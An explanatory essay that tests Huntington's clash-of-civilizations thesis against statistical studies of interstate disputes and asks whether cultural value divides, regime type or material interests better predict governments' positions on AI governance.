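# Do cultural value divides predict conflict over how AI is governed?

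## Huntington's prediction and what counts as a test of it

In *The Clash of Civilizations?* (1993), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted that the main conflicts of the coming era would divide peoples by culture, above all by religion, rather than by ideology as the Cold War had. Researchers have since checked the prediction against decades of disputes between states. Some commentators now expect a similar split over AI governance, meaning the laws, treaties, standards and institutions that direct or limit artificial intelligence.

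Cultural value divides, the differences that surveys find in what populations consider important, are at best a weak predictor of conflict over how AI is governed. A government's material interests, its strength in AI and how it rules at home usually predict its position better, though the record on AI is short and none of these factors fits every case.

Huntington's thesis is widely cited and taught, but specialists mostly reject it. By 2018 his article had more than 13,500 citations on Google Scholar and the book based on it nearly 22,000, according to *Samuel Huntington and the Clash of Civilizations* (2026), a course reader. Paul Musgrave, who introduced H-Diplo's *The Clash of Civilizations in the IR Classroom* (2019), a round table of international relations scholars, found it on 4,317 syllabi, slightly more than *Hamlet*, and wrote that statistical tests of the years since the Cold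 War give it no support. Gokmen (2011), however, found that between 1816 and 2001 pairs of states from different civilizations were more prone to conflict than pairs from the same one, though most of that period predates the one Huntington was writing about.

### The thesis

For forty years diplomats and scholars had sorted countries by their place in the rivalry between communism and liberal democracy. When the Soviet Union collapsed they needed another scheme, and the early 1990s brought wars that the old one did not explain, including those in Yugoslavia and the Caucasus. Huntington proposed that the source of conflict would be cultural, not "primarily ideological or primarily economic". He expected states to remain the most powerful actors, but thought the principal conflicts would be between states and groups from different civilizations.

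Huntington defined a civilization as the broadest cultural grouping with which people identify, short of the human species. In his example, a resident of Rome may feel Roman, Italian, Catholic, Christian, European and Western, and Western is the civilization. His 1993 list has seven or eight civilizations: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and possibly African. In *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order* (1996), he renamed the Confucian group Sinic to include the related cultures of Vietnam and Korea and the Chinese communities abroad, and he remained unsure whether to count an African civilization. He also argued that Buddhism, though a major religion, had not become the basis of a major civilization. In *Identity and Conflict*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006) nevertheless count nine civilizations in his scheme, with the Buddhist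 countries as one of them.

Huntington gave six reasons why such groups would clash. Civilizations differ over basic matters, such as the relation of the individual to the group or of the citizen to the state, and those differences took centuries to form. Migration and trade bring their members into closer contact, which makes them more aware of their differences. Economic modernization weakens local and national loyalties, and religion takes their place. The West was at a peak of power, and elites elsewhere were responding by returning to their own traditions. Cultural identity is harder to change than political opinion; in his example, a communist can become a democrat, but a Russian cannot become an Estonian. Finally, trade was becoming more regional, which he thought both depended on a common culture and strengthened it. Most of these trends were under way long before 1989, but he argued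 that from then on governments could no longer gather support by appealing to ideology and would appeal to religion and civilization instead.

Huntington expected civilizations to clash at two levels. Neighbouring groups along the borders between civilizations would fight over territory. States from different civilizations would compete for military and economic power, promote their own values and struggle for control of international institutions. The book's list of issues between leading states includes influence over the United Nations and the World Bank, arms control, trade and investment, so disputes over rules are part of the thesis. Near the end of the 1993 article, he also hypothesized that successful international institutions are more likely to develop within civilizations than across them.

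Huntington called the most powerful and culturally central states of a civilization its core states. China is the core state of the Sinic civilization, Russia of the Orthodox and India of the Hindu, while Japan is a civilization with a single state. The West has two cores, the United States and a Franco-German core in Europe. Islam, Latin America and Africa have no core state. Huntington expected countries to align with the core state of their own civilization because they would accept discipline from cultural kin that they would refuse from strangers. Core states would keep order among their kin and bargain with one another. He thought direct war between core states was unlikely unless they faced each other across a civilizational border, a local war drew them in, or the balance of power shifted. A long peace between the United States and China would therefore not refute him. Rivalry between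 them over institutions and trade would fit his thesis, but it would also fit almost any other theory of great powers.

Huntington's claim that culture would displace ideology and economics is about their relative weight. In its last years the Soviet government backed Azerbaijan, where former communists ruled; after the Soviet collapse, Huntington wrote, Russian troops fought on the side of Christian Armenia. On economics, he held that American quarrels with Europe were as serious as those with Japan but stirred less feeling, which he attributed to culture. Huntington also accepted in the book that states still pursue wealth and power, and that what democracies have in common keeps them from fighting each other. Regime type therefore has its own effect even in his account, and the dispute is over how much remains for culture to explain.

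Huntington wrote in the preface that he did not intend the book as social science, but he proposed testing it by whether it predicted events more accurately than rival schemes, and he gave an example. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, reasoning from power and borders, had judged Russia and Ukraine ripe for a security rivalry that could end in war. Huntington played down the chance of war between two largely Orthodox peoples. He thought it more likely that Ukraine would split between its Orthodox east and its west, where many Christians follow Eastern rites but accept the authority of Rome. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Mearsheimer's forecast did better, although the separatist fighting in the east after 2014 partly resembled the split Huntington described. A single case is weak evidence about general tendencies, but comparing predictions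 is a sound test. To pass it, culture has to predict better than regime type, interests, alliances and capabilities (the power a state has in the matter at hand).

### Civilization, values, regime type and rhetoric

Studies of "culture" measure several different things, and a finding about one need not hold for another. Researchers assign each country to a civilization, so two countries either share one or do not. They measure values by surveying people about religion, authority, family or freedom. From the answers, or from language and religion, they can calculate cultural distance, a continuous measure on which two countries of the same civilization may be far apart. Huntington moved easily between civilization and values. He cited a review of 100 comparative studies, whose author had concluded that the values most important in the West are the least important worldwide. That conclusion,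 if correct, implies a gap between the West and everyone else, but it does not show that the other civilizations differ from each other where he drew the lines.

Regime type is the way a government rules, on a scale from autocracy to democracy. Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) treat a difference in regime type as a separate possible source of conflict. Regime type and civilization overlap only in part. North and South Korea share a civilization but have opposite regimes, and India and Japan are democracies outside the West. Still, the overlap makes the two explanations hard to tell apart in the cases that matter most for rule-making. At the UN World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in 1993, by Huntington's account, a bloc of about fifty non-Western states opposed the Western countries over whether human rights are universal and whether donors may tie aid to them. The fifteen most active were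 Cuba, Myanmar, four Confucian countries and nine Muslim ones. Huntington read this as a division between civilizations. But most of the fifteen were also autocracies, which had their own reasons to dislike outside monitoring, so a theory based on regime type would have predicted much the same group. It would also have explained Cuba's position better, since the other Latin American countries often sided with the West.

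Leaders' civilizational rhetoric may well reflect the pressure their governments are under at home, but it is poor evidence of alignment until somebody compares it with votes, treaties or troop movements. Saddam Hussein presented the Gulf War as a war between Islam and the West, although he had invaded one Arab state and then faced a coalition that included others. Gartzke and Gleditsch give an older example of alignment that didn't match religion. In 1494 Pope Alexander VI, threatened by the Christian king of France, sought a military alliance with the Muslim sultan in Constantinople. Huntington knew that few Muslim governments had openly backed Iraq, but he gave more weight to the crowds and clerics who did, and to the Arab governments that had drifted out of the coalition by 1993.

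### How a statistical test works

A list of clashes between civilizations leaves out the countries that differ in culture but live in peace with each other. Researchers therefore study pairs of states, called dyads, usually observed once a year. The 184 states that Huntington counted in the 1990s form 16,836 pairs (184 × 183 ÷ 2), nearly all of which are at peace in any given year. For each pair, researchers record whether the two states belong to the same civilization and whether they had a militarized interstate dispute.

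The standard record of such disputes is the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014. It includes every case in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, with or without deaths. Many disputes have several participants, so the compilers split them into opposing pairs, which turns roughly 300 disputes from 1993 to 2001 into more than 500 two-state disputes. For those years, a pair is counted only if the two states took action against each other. For earlier years, researchers had to either assume that all opponents in a dispute confronted one another or find out for themselves which ones had.

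Gartzke and Gleditsch, who studied the period after the Second World War, give these totals:

| Pair of states | Pair-years without a dispute | Pair-years with a dispute | Share with a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different civilizations | 428,905 | 1,708 | 0.40% |
| Same civilization | 80,188 | 982 | 1.21% |

Of the disputes, 63 percent are between different civilizations. That is a smaller share than chance alone would produce, because 84 percent of all pairs cross a civilizational line. The 63 percent figure therefore doesn't support Huntington's prediction, though it would seem to without that comparison.

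An odds ratio expresses the comparison in one number. The odds of a dispute are the number of pair-years with a dispute divided by the number without one. They were 1,708 ÷ 428,905, or about 0.0040, for pairs from different civilizations, and 982 ÷ 80,188, or about 0.0122, for pairs from the same civilization. Dividing 0.0040 by 0.0122 gives an odds ratio of about 0.33, so the odds of a dispute across civilizations were about a third of the odds within them. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, and Huntington's prediction implies a ratio above 1.

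These raw totals do not yet refute Huntington. Countries of the same civilization are often neighbours, and neighbours have more to quarrel over. As an invented example, suppose that neighbours have a dispute in 4 percent of years and distant pairs in 0.2 percent, whatever their cultures. Suppose also that a quarter of same-civilization pairs are neighbours, but only a twentieth of other pairs. Same-civilization pairs would then have disputes in 1.15 percent of years and other pairs in 0.39 percent. This is almost exactly the gap in the table, even though culture has no effect in the example.

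A control variable is a factor, such as distance, that the researcher holds constant in order to remove this kind of distortion. The usual tool is an equation called a logistic regression:

log(odds of a dispute) = a + b × (different civilization) + c × (distance) + d × (regime type) + …

The researcher estimates a, b, c and d from the data. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power b then gives the odds ratio for a difference of civilization, among pairs that are alike on the equation's other variables. Common controls are shared borders, alliances, regime type and relative power. The Correlates of War Project's *Data Sets* include a measure of national capabilities that can be used for power, built from six indicators, including military spending and energy consumption. Controls can even reverse a result. Gartzke and Gleditsch point out that pairs of states that trade more also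 fight more, but that they fight less once the analysis controls for distance.

Controls can also remove part of the effect being tested. If states ally with their cultural kin, as Huntington expected, then alliances are one way a common culture keeps the peace, and a model that holds alliances constant will understate culture's effect.

Gartzke and Gleditsch suspect that Huntington separated Orthodox from Catholic countries because of the fighting in the Balkans at the time, while he put Catholics and Protestants, who had fought long wars against each other, in a single Western category. Categories based on recent wars will appear to predict those wars. Gartzke and Gleditsch prefer traits that a researcher can identify in advance, such as language and religion. They add that a state rarely contains only one group. About a fifth of Iraq's people, for example, are not Arabs. Huntington was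 forecasting the world after the Cold War, so data from before 1990 test his forecast only indirectly. He raised this objection to early tests of his work.

### From disputes to rules

None of this is about rule-making. One common definition of war requires more than 1,000 battle deaths. A militarized dispute may involve only a threat of force. In a diplomatic dispute, governments protest, recall ambassadors or impose sanctions without threatening force. Militarized and diplomatic disputes are hard to separate in practice. The University of Alabama's *Data User Agreement*, a page of conflict data sets, separately lists cases that entered the Correlates of War record because of a protest, although no military action took place.

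Countries can disagree over rules without being hostile to each other, as close allies do when they vote against each other on treaty texts. Enemies also sometimes sign the same treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

Applying Huntington's prediction to AI governance takes two inferences. The first is that cultural difference leads to conflict between states, and the second is that whatever leads to conflict also divides governments when they write rules. Studies of disputes can support or weaken the first inference, but they cannot establish the second. Culture might have no effect on the use of force and still shape how governments vote on privacy or free speech, or it might matter in border wars but not in a committee on technical standards. Only the record of rule-making, such as UN votes, signatures, national laws and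 trade restrictions, can show whether culture divides governments there. The argument also needs a reason why a population's values would affect negotiations, since governments do the negotiating and may want things their publics have not thought about.

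## Why differing values might or might not divide governments over AI

Most people who predict that AI governance will split by values expect the split to be between democracies and autocracies, not between Huntington's civilizations. Some critics reply that governments misunderstand each other more than they disagree, and others argue that money and power explain governments' positions better than values do. Theories of conflict are compatible with both the prediction and the criticism, because differing values give governments a reason to disagree about a rule that binds them all, but little reason to compete over chips, which nearly every government wants whatever its values.

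### Who predicts a split

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan American body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, delivered its final report. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that the "AI competition is also a values competition". They pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression, at home and increasingly abroad. They did not expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and wanted democracies to build privacy protection into the technology and promote democratic norms for its use. Work put it more strongly in a remark quoted by the consulting firm WestExec, saying that the competition was about values "at its core".

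Much of the advice in NSCAI's *Final Report* would make sense without any theory of values. The *Final Report* urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with its allies. Schmidt and Work worried that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. A government that cared only about power would worry about the same things. The commissioners also expected some agreement with autocracies. They wanted Russia and China to promise, as the United States already had, that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. They rejected a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it was not in American interests.

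The best-known account of the divide is *Digital Empires* (2023), by Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University. The book describes three models for regulating the digital economy. The American model relies on markets and mostly limits the government's role to national security. The Chinese model uses technology to strengthen the economy and keep the Communist Party in control. The European model is based on individual rights such as privacy and dignity, which the government is expected to protect against both companies and the state. Bradford traces these differences to "diverging economic theories, political ideologies, and cultural identities", so culture is only part of the explanation. The models also separate the United States from Europe, which Huntington grouped together as the West. Bradford concedes that no government follows its model consistently, but argues that each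 falls back on it when facing hard choices, and that the persistent differences fuel conflict.

Bradford had hoped that the United States and the European Union would set aside their quarrels and challenge China together. Two years after the book appeared, Bradford wrote that such a coalition no longer seemed achievable, because the United States was retreating from democracy and the rule of law and had adopted some of China's methods. In a March 2026 interview for Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026), she saw "a real convergence toward the state-driven model" and pointed to American chip subsidies, export restrictions and government stakes in companies. Europe, meanwhile, was considering looser rules. She still regards the three models as distinct, but because they have changed this much in three years, they probably depend on something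 less permanent than the centuries-old differences Huntington had in mind.

Politicians have described the divide more sharply. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance accused authoritarian regimes of using AI to control their citizens and of subsidizing cheap technology for export, according to *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The second accusation is about trade rather than values. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, introduced its commission's report on AI by describing a "generational struggle" between the vision of the United States and its partners and that of authoritarian states such as China and Russia. This again divides governments by regime type, since it puts Russia and China, the core states of different civilizations, on the same side.

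Chinese officials use the word "civilizations" to argue against a split. In July 2026, at a meeting of representatives from around 80 countries and international organizations, the Chinese official Liu Bin named "mutual learning among civilizations" as a principle of AI governance, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also invited every country to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. The ministry's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative claimed an equal right to develop AI for all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", and opposed "drawing ideological lines". A ministry spokesman repeated the point in reply to Vance.

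This language fits several explanations equally well. The reference to social systems protects a one-party state from criticism of how it rules. In the same passage of the initiative, the ministry objected to technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, as one would expect from a country that cannot freely buy the best chips. In September 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs focused on wealth instead, warning against leaving AI governance to rich nations. Such appeals may win support from governments that share neither China's culture nor its political system.

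### Misunderstanding, interest and capability

Kiron Skinner, then director of policy planning at the US State Department, also used Huntington's vocabulary in 2019, when she described competition with China as "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology". ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, quote this as an example of rhetoric that adds to mistrust. They argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding undermines trust between East Asia and the West, compared with fundamental disagreement.

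ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give the example of China's social credit system, which they describe as a collection of separate systems, though Western commentators often describe it as a single score for every citizen. By their account, financial institutions issue most of the scores, and many of the measures target fraud and corruption in local government. Another example is privacy, which Western observers assume China hardly protects, although the Chinese authorities banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet privacy standards. Chinese observers tend to treat the United States as if it were the whole West and miss how much US privacy law differs from Europe's.

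These examples show that misunderstandings exist, but nobody has measured how much they matter compared with real disagreements. Some of the examples come from a 2019 workshop of scholars from Britain, mainland China, Hong Kong and Japan, many of whom already worked together across borders and may have been unusually hopeful about cooperation. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues themselves expect deep disagreements to remain over how closely civilian and military sectors should work together, and over the relationship between the individual, society and the state, which Huntington also stressed.

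Governments may agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it, which legal scholars call an incompletely theorized agreement. Western philosophies and Buddhism, for instance, give very different importance to the individual, yet people from both traditions support the same human rights. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that such norms may have hardly any content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a norm is more robust if people can justify it on several grounds. They add that countries do not need common rules for everything. For example, societies may weigh the trade-offs of AI in health care differently, and so have good reason to regulate it differently.

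*Lost in Translation* (2026) gives some support to Wong's worry. Many of its participants said that widely used AI ethics frameworks fail to carry over to other places because they assume particular cultural ideas of harm, fairness and appropriateness. If they are right, two governments could sign the same text but mean different things by it, and their dispute would return when they applied it. The participants also blamed unequal participation and slow-adapting institutions, which are problems of power at least as much as of culture.

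The fullest case that interests matter more than ideas is *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (Huq, 2025), a review of Bradford's book. It compares what governments do rather than what they say. The American government has funded its technology industry for decades, from the military spending that gave rise to Silicon Valley to the roughly $39 billion in manufacturing incentives under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It has also used the central position of American firms in world communications and finance to pressure Russia, Iran and even Europe. Huq argues that a government truly committed to free markets would rarely do these things.

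Huq explains European policy in a similar way. The EU has few large technology companies, so strict digital rules meet little opposition at home and mostly cost foreign firms. He doubts that such rules give Europe much influence, writing that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "has no regiments." Trade also limits what allies will do for each other. Despite a long American campaign against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, only ten European countries had banned it by February 2024, which Huq links to Europe's dependence on the Chinese market.

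Huq accepts that ideas play some part. He agrees that China has a distinctive model, in which the party's survival comes before the interests of any company, and that long-standing habits of government help to explain it. He also expects energy, raw materials and military power to matter more to the great powers than digital rules do. He thinks the lower stakes could make it easier for governments to agree on some of those rules.

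Interests are easy to find behind a policy once a government has adopted it. Huq explains Europe's strict rules by its shortage of technology companies. Bradford reports that the EU is now reconsidering some of those rules to become more competitive, a goal that stems from the same shortage. An interest that explains both strict rules and their relaxation does not explain much by itself. Huq similarly complains that Bradford can answer any counterexample by saying that the models describe only central tendencies. Both accounts need predictions, made in advance, about which governments will agree and on what.

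### When two sides fail to settle

Fighting is expensive, so two governments that could foresee the result would both do better to agree on it beforehand. *Brave Old World* (D'Amato and Russo, 2025) follows a tradition in political science that treats war as a failure of bargaining. Bargaining may fail because the two sides have different information, cannot trust each other to keep a deal, or cannot divide what they both want.

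Different information can make a deal impossible. Suppose that A and B both claim something worth 1, and that each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. Because they have different information, each believes it would win with a probability of 0.65. Each therefore expects a fight to bring it 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, and refuses any smaller share. Together they demand 1.10, but there is only 1 to divide, so no deal can satisfy both.

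More generally, the two sides cannot settle if

(A's estimate of A's chances + B's estimate of B's chances) − 1 > A's cost + B's cost

The left side is their combined optimism. It would be zero if they agreed about the likely result, because their estimates would then add up to 1. In the example it is 0.65 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, which is more than the combined cost of 0.20. If B adopted A's estimate, B would accept anything above 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25. Both would then accept any deal that gave A between 0.55 and 0.75.

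This can happen even if A and B have the same values, because they only have to disagree about who would win. Cultural differences can make that disagreement larger. D'Amato and Russo find fewer conflicts between countries with similar folktales. They argue that peoples with different traditions have different expectations of how others will behave, so they are more likely to mistrust and misread each other. They present this as an alternative to Huntington's view that cultural identities are inherently antagonistic.

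ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give examples that would fit this model. American reports of how much the Chinese government invests in AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Few English-speaking researchers can follow work published in Chinese, though Chinese researchers can usually follow work in English. Both problems could distort a government's estimate of how it would fare in a contest over AI.

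But a misjudgement can also make conflict less likely. If A overrated B and put its own chances at 0.5 instead of 0.65, combined optimism would fall to 0.15, and a deal would become possible. In 2021 Schmidt and Work feared that China would overtake the United States within a decade. In this simple model, such pessimism favours compromise. But it can make conflict more likely if the weakening side expects its rival to grow stronger and then break the deal. Accurate information would not solve that problem of trust.

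In a dispute over rules, the equivalent of fighting is for each government to keep its own rule and try to get others to adopt it. The cost is that companies have to make different versions of their products, which Bradford calls expensive and complex. Huq notes that software that detects users' locations is making it easier to offer different versions. If the cost to each side fell from 0.1 to 0.05, a combined optimism of just over 0.10 would be enough to prevent a deal. Governments might then keep separate rules even if they understood each other fairly well.

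The translations and researcher exchanges that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend should bring governments closer if cultural differences cause them to misread each other. If those differences lead governments to want different things, better translation may only make clear how much they disagree.

### Rival goods and shared rules

The bargaining model assumes that both sides want the same thing. In *War and Relatedness*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2013) ask when they would, using the example of two people in a room with a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich. If their tastes are similar, both may want the ham and fight over it, but if their tastes differ, each can take the one they prefer. The two people also have to share one television. People with similar tastes can easily agree on a programme, while those with different tastes fight over the remote control.

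A sandwich is a rival good, because one person can have it only if the other does not. Territory is the usual example in international politics. A television is a public good, because two people can watch it at once. A shared rule is like the television because it binds all parties alike, so they can disagree only about what it should contain.

Spolaore and Wacziarg build this into a model of how populations inherit their preferences. Each population is one of two types, and it keeps the type of its parent population with probability μ, which lies between one half and one. Two sibling populations, which have the same parent, are alike if both kept its type or both changed. The probability of that is

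μ² + (1 − μ)²

Cousin populations have only a grandparent in common, so there are four steps at which a type can change. They are alike if the number of changes is even, which has a probability of

μ⁴ + 6μ²(1 − μ)² + (1 − μ)⁴

If μ is 0.8, siblings are alike with a probability of 0.68 and cousins with a probability of about 0.56.

Suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize that is one of two types. The prize is worth 1 to a state that prefers its type and 0.6 to a state that prefers the other, and each state loses 0.4 by fighting, whoever wins. A state that prefers the prize's type expects to gain 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.1 from fighting. A state that prefers the other type expects 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.1, so it stays out. War therefore breaks out only if both states prefer the type of prize in dispute. The two types are equally common, which halves the probabilities above to 0.34 for siblings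 and 0.28 for cousins, so the more closely related pair is more likely to fight.

The result is reversed for public goods. When populations disagree over which type of good to share, related ones more often want the same type and so have less to fight about. Spolaore and Wacziarg think that wars between states have mostly been about rival goods, and they find that closely related populations have fought each other more often. They mention that states could also disagree over shared problems such as climate change, terrorism and financial instability, but consider such disputes a small part of the historical record. If they are right, cultural similarity could make war more likely while making agreement on rules easier.

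Spolaore and Wacziarg do not discuss AI, so applying their distinction to it is an inference. Advanced chips are rival goods, since a chip in an American data centre cannot also be in a Chinese one. The United States, China, the EU and the Gulf states want them for much the same purposes, so the theory predicts that they will compete whatever their cultures. Making more chips should ease the competition, but two countries cannot both be ahead. The NSCAI proposed that the United States stay two generations ahead of China, a goal it could reach only if China failed to catch up.

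A common standard for AI would require governments to follow the same rules, so differences in their values could make it harder to agree. For example, governments that give different weight to privacy and public order have reason to disagree about when the police may use face recognition, while those with similar priorities should find it easier to agree. By this reasoning, value divides should matter more for AI rules than they have for wars.

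Governments with different values can often avoid conflict by setting their own rules. Each can regulate how its own police use AI, for example, and leave the others alone. It is harder to do without common rules when one country's choices affect the rest. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give the example of military systems that respond to events too quickly for human judgement and could escalate a crisis. Another of their examples is AI that companies develop in one region and people use in another. Values are most likely to divide governments in cases like these, where they disagree over a rule and cannot each follow their own.

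Many standards also involve competition. If a standard suits the technology of one country's companies, companies elsewhere lose business, so governments with identical values may quarrel over it. Official Chinese language mixes shared benefit with competition. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "an international public good". But the ministry also complains that other countries restrict the supply of AI technology, which would be impossible if AI were a public good in the economists' strict sense, because nobody can be kept from using such a good.

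The theory also assumes that each state acts on the preferences of its whole population. Spolaore and Wacziarg acknowledge that they leave out undemocratic rulers with aims of their own. That is a serious gap, because the governments in question include China, Russia and the Gulf monarchies. Public opinion can still influence policy in such states. Huq cites the legal scholar Mark Jia, who argues that China's privacy laws serve partly to calm public anger over the abuse of personal data. But those laws follow the European model only as far as it suits the Communist Party.

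### What each account predicts

The four accounts can be told apart only where their predictions differ. In the table below, "culture" means Huntington's civilizations. The interest account assumes that countries with leading AI companies resist rules that would restrain those companies, and that countries without them want access to chips and investment. No single writer makes all of these predictions, but each follows from the logic of its account.

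Agreement between the United States and the Gulf states would be the clearest evidence for the interest account, since culture and regime type both predict that they will differ. Agreement between China and Russia would count against the culture account, but it could reflect either their similar regimes or a common wish to weaken American control of technology. A split between the United States and the EU would also point to interests, although Bradford would expect one because of their different ideas about markets and rights. Japan and China are a poor test because most of the accounts predict that they will differ. India is a better test because each account places it differently, and Bradford notes that it wants more control over its own data and technology.

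| Governments | Culture | Regime type | Interest or capability | Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and EU | Agree: both mainly Western | Agree: both democratic | Disagree on rules for large AI companies, most of which are American | Agree: most EU members belong to NATO |
| China and Russia | Disagree: Sinic and Orthodox | Agree: both autocratic | Agree in opposing American technology controls | Agree to some extent: a 2001 treaty provides for consultation but not for mutual defence |
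| Japan and China | Disagree: separate civilizations | Disagree: democracy and autocracy | Mixed: Japan supplies materials for making chips but also competes with China | Disagree: Japan is an American ally |
| US and Gulf states | Disagree: Western and Islamic | Disagree: democracy and monarchies | Agree: American companies have chips to sell, and the Gulf states have money and energy | Agree to some extent: close military ties, but no treaty like NATO's |
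| India | Takes its own position, as the core state of Hindu civilization | Sides with the US, the EU and Japan | Sides with whoever offers technology, and resists rules that favour the leaders | Has no fixed side, since it avoids defence pacts |

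## Studies that sort countries into civilizations

Researchers who sort countries into Huntington's civilizations mostly find that, after controlling for distance, power and similar factors, countries from different civilizations are no more likely to come into conflict than countries from the same one. The main exception is a study by the economist Gunes Gokmen, which found a higher risk of disputes between civilizations in the decade after the Cold War. That result matters because Huntington was writing about those years, but it depends on which countries and control variables the analysis includes.

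### The baseline and the effect of distance

Gartzke and Gleditsch's totals include 2,690 disputes, 1,708 between states from different civilizations and 982 between states from the same one. If the disputes had been spread evenly over all pairs of states, the counts would have been about 2,263 and 427. Disputes between civilizations were therefore a quarter below the expected number, and disputes within civilizations were more than twice as common as expected.

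Gartzke and Gleditsch also looked for a well-known conflict within each of nine civilizations and between each pair of them. They found one within every civilization, even Japan, which has only one state but had a civil war at the time of the Meiji Restoration. For many of the 36 pairs, such as African and Sinic, they found it hard to name any armed conflict. Distance is the obvious reason, since few African states could send an army to East Asia or would have anything to gain there.

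Gokmen (2011), in *Clash of Civilizations*, a draft covering 1816 to 2001, shows how much distance matters. Gokmen counted displays and uses of force as disputes, but not threats. Without controls, a pair of countries from different civilizations was about 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a dispute in a given year than a pair from the same one. After controlling for shared borders, distance, land area and lack of access to the sea, pairs from different civilizations were 0.13 percentage points more likely to have a dispute. Gartzke and Gleditsch, however, who measured culture by language and religion, still found somewhat more conflict between culturally similar countries after controlling for geography.

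### The first tests and Huntington's reply

Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000), in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, ran one of the first prominent tests of Huntington's thesis, using militarized disputes from 1950 to 1992. After controlling for shared borders, alliances, relative power, democracy and trade, they found that pairs of countries from different civilizations were no more likely to have a dispute than pairs from the same one. Disputes between the West and other civilizations, including Islam, were no more common than disputes between or within most other groups. Disputes between civilizations became rarer as the Cold War waned, although Huntington expected them to replace the superpower rivalry.

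Disputes were significantly less likely only among Western countries. (A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, by convention less than one time in twenty.) Islamic, Orthodox and Latin American countries were not significantly more peaceful among themselves, which suggests that a common culture does not keep the peace by itself. Having a dominant core state, democratic or not, also did little to reduce disputes within a civilization, although Huntington had expected core states to keep order there.

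Russett and colleagues also tested whether civilization affects conflict indirectly, through the factors they had controlled for. Civilization did little to explain countries' political institutions or how much they trade, but it helped predict which countries form alliances. This supports Huntington's expectation that states align with their cultural kin. It may also be more relevant to rule-making than the findings on disputes, because governments negotiate and sign alliances. Still, Russett and colleagues concluded that civilization had no important indirect influence on conflict.

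Henderson and Tucker (2001), in *Clear and Present Strangers*, studied only wars between states, from 1816 to 1992. Up to 1945, states of similar civilizations were more likely to fight each other than states of different ones. From 1946 to 1988, civilization made no significant difference, which they accept is consistent with Huntington's view that the Cold War had held cultural conflicts in check. It made no significant difference from 1989 to 1992 either, but four years are too few to show much about something as rare as war.

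Chiozza (2002), in *Is There a Clash of Civilizations?*, extended the record to 1997 and used Kosimo, a German data set that includes nonviolent crises and disputes. Even on this broad definition, there were only 3,142 disputes in 400,165 pair-years. Ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of such rare events, so Chiozza kept all the disputes and a random tenth of the pair-years without disputes, and used a version that corrects for both the rarity and the sampling. He also let the effect of civilization vary with other conditions, such as whether the two countries shared a border.

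Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2010), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Apart?*, reprint Chiozza's coefficients. The coefficient for a difference of civilization is −2.20, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.11. That looks like a huge effect, but it applies only to pairs that do not share a border and have a value of zero on the other conditions. For neighbours, the model adds 1.16:

−2.20 + 1.16 = −1.04, and e^−1.04 ≈ 0.35

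Even neighbouring countries had fewer disputes when they belonged to different civilizations. The extra term for the years after 1989 was 0.07, far too small to distinguish from zero. Chiozza concluded that the first eight years after the Cold War did not support Huntington's thesis.

Huntington (2000), in *Try Again*, replied that Russett and colleagues had tested a claim he had never made. He wrote that his book was about the world after the Cold War, and that an analysis of conflicts during the Cold War "can neither prove nor disprove its ...". Only three of the 43 years they studied came after 1989. According to Che (2019), in *The Clash of Civilizations? Statistical Evidence from Armed Conflicts, 1989–2015*, Huntington also objected that they had looked only at disputes between states. Most fighting since the Cold War has been between a government and an armed group, and he asked them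 to repeat the test with such conflicts included.

Both objections are fair, and the first applies to Henderson and Tucker too. But it also means that Huntington's supporters can't use older conflicts as evidence for his forecast. In the reply, he quoted his book's aim of describing how politics after the Cold War would differ from politics "during and before" it.

### Tests that answer the reply

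Two of the three scholars Huntington had criticized returned to the question with data up to 2001, which included the invasion of Afghanistan. Oneal and Russett (2004), in *À la recherche de la paix dans un monde d’après-guerre froide*, counted only disputes in which at least one combatant died. They used much the same controls as before, and added shared membership in international organizations and the number of years since a pair's last dispute. The part of their equation that concerns civilization is

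log(odds of a fatal dispute) = … + 0.301 × (different civilization) − 0.278 × (different civilization, after 1989)

During the Cold War only the first term applies, which gives an odds ratio of e^0.301, or about 1.35. After 1989 both terms apply and add up to 0.023, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.02. A typical pair of neighbouring states had a 0.59 percent chance of a fatal dispute in any year, and an odds ratio of 1.02 would raise that chance to 0.60 percent.

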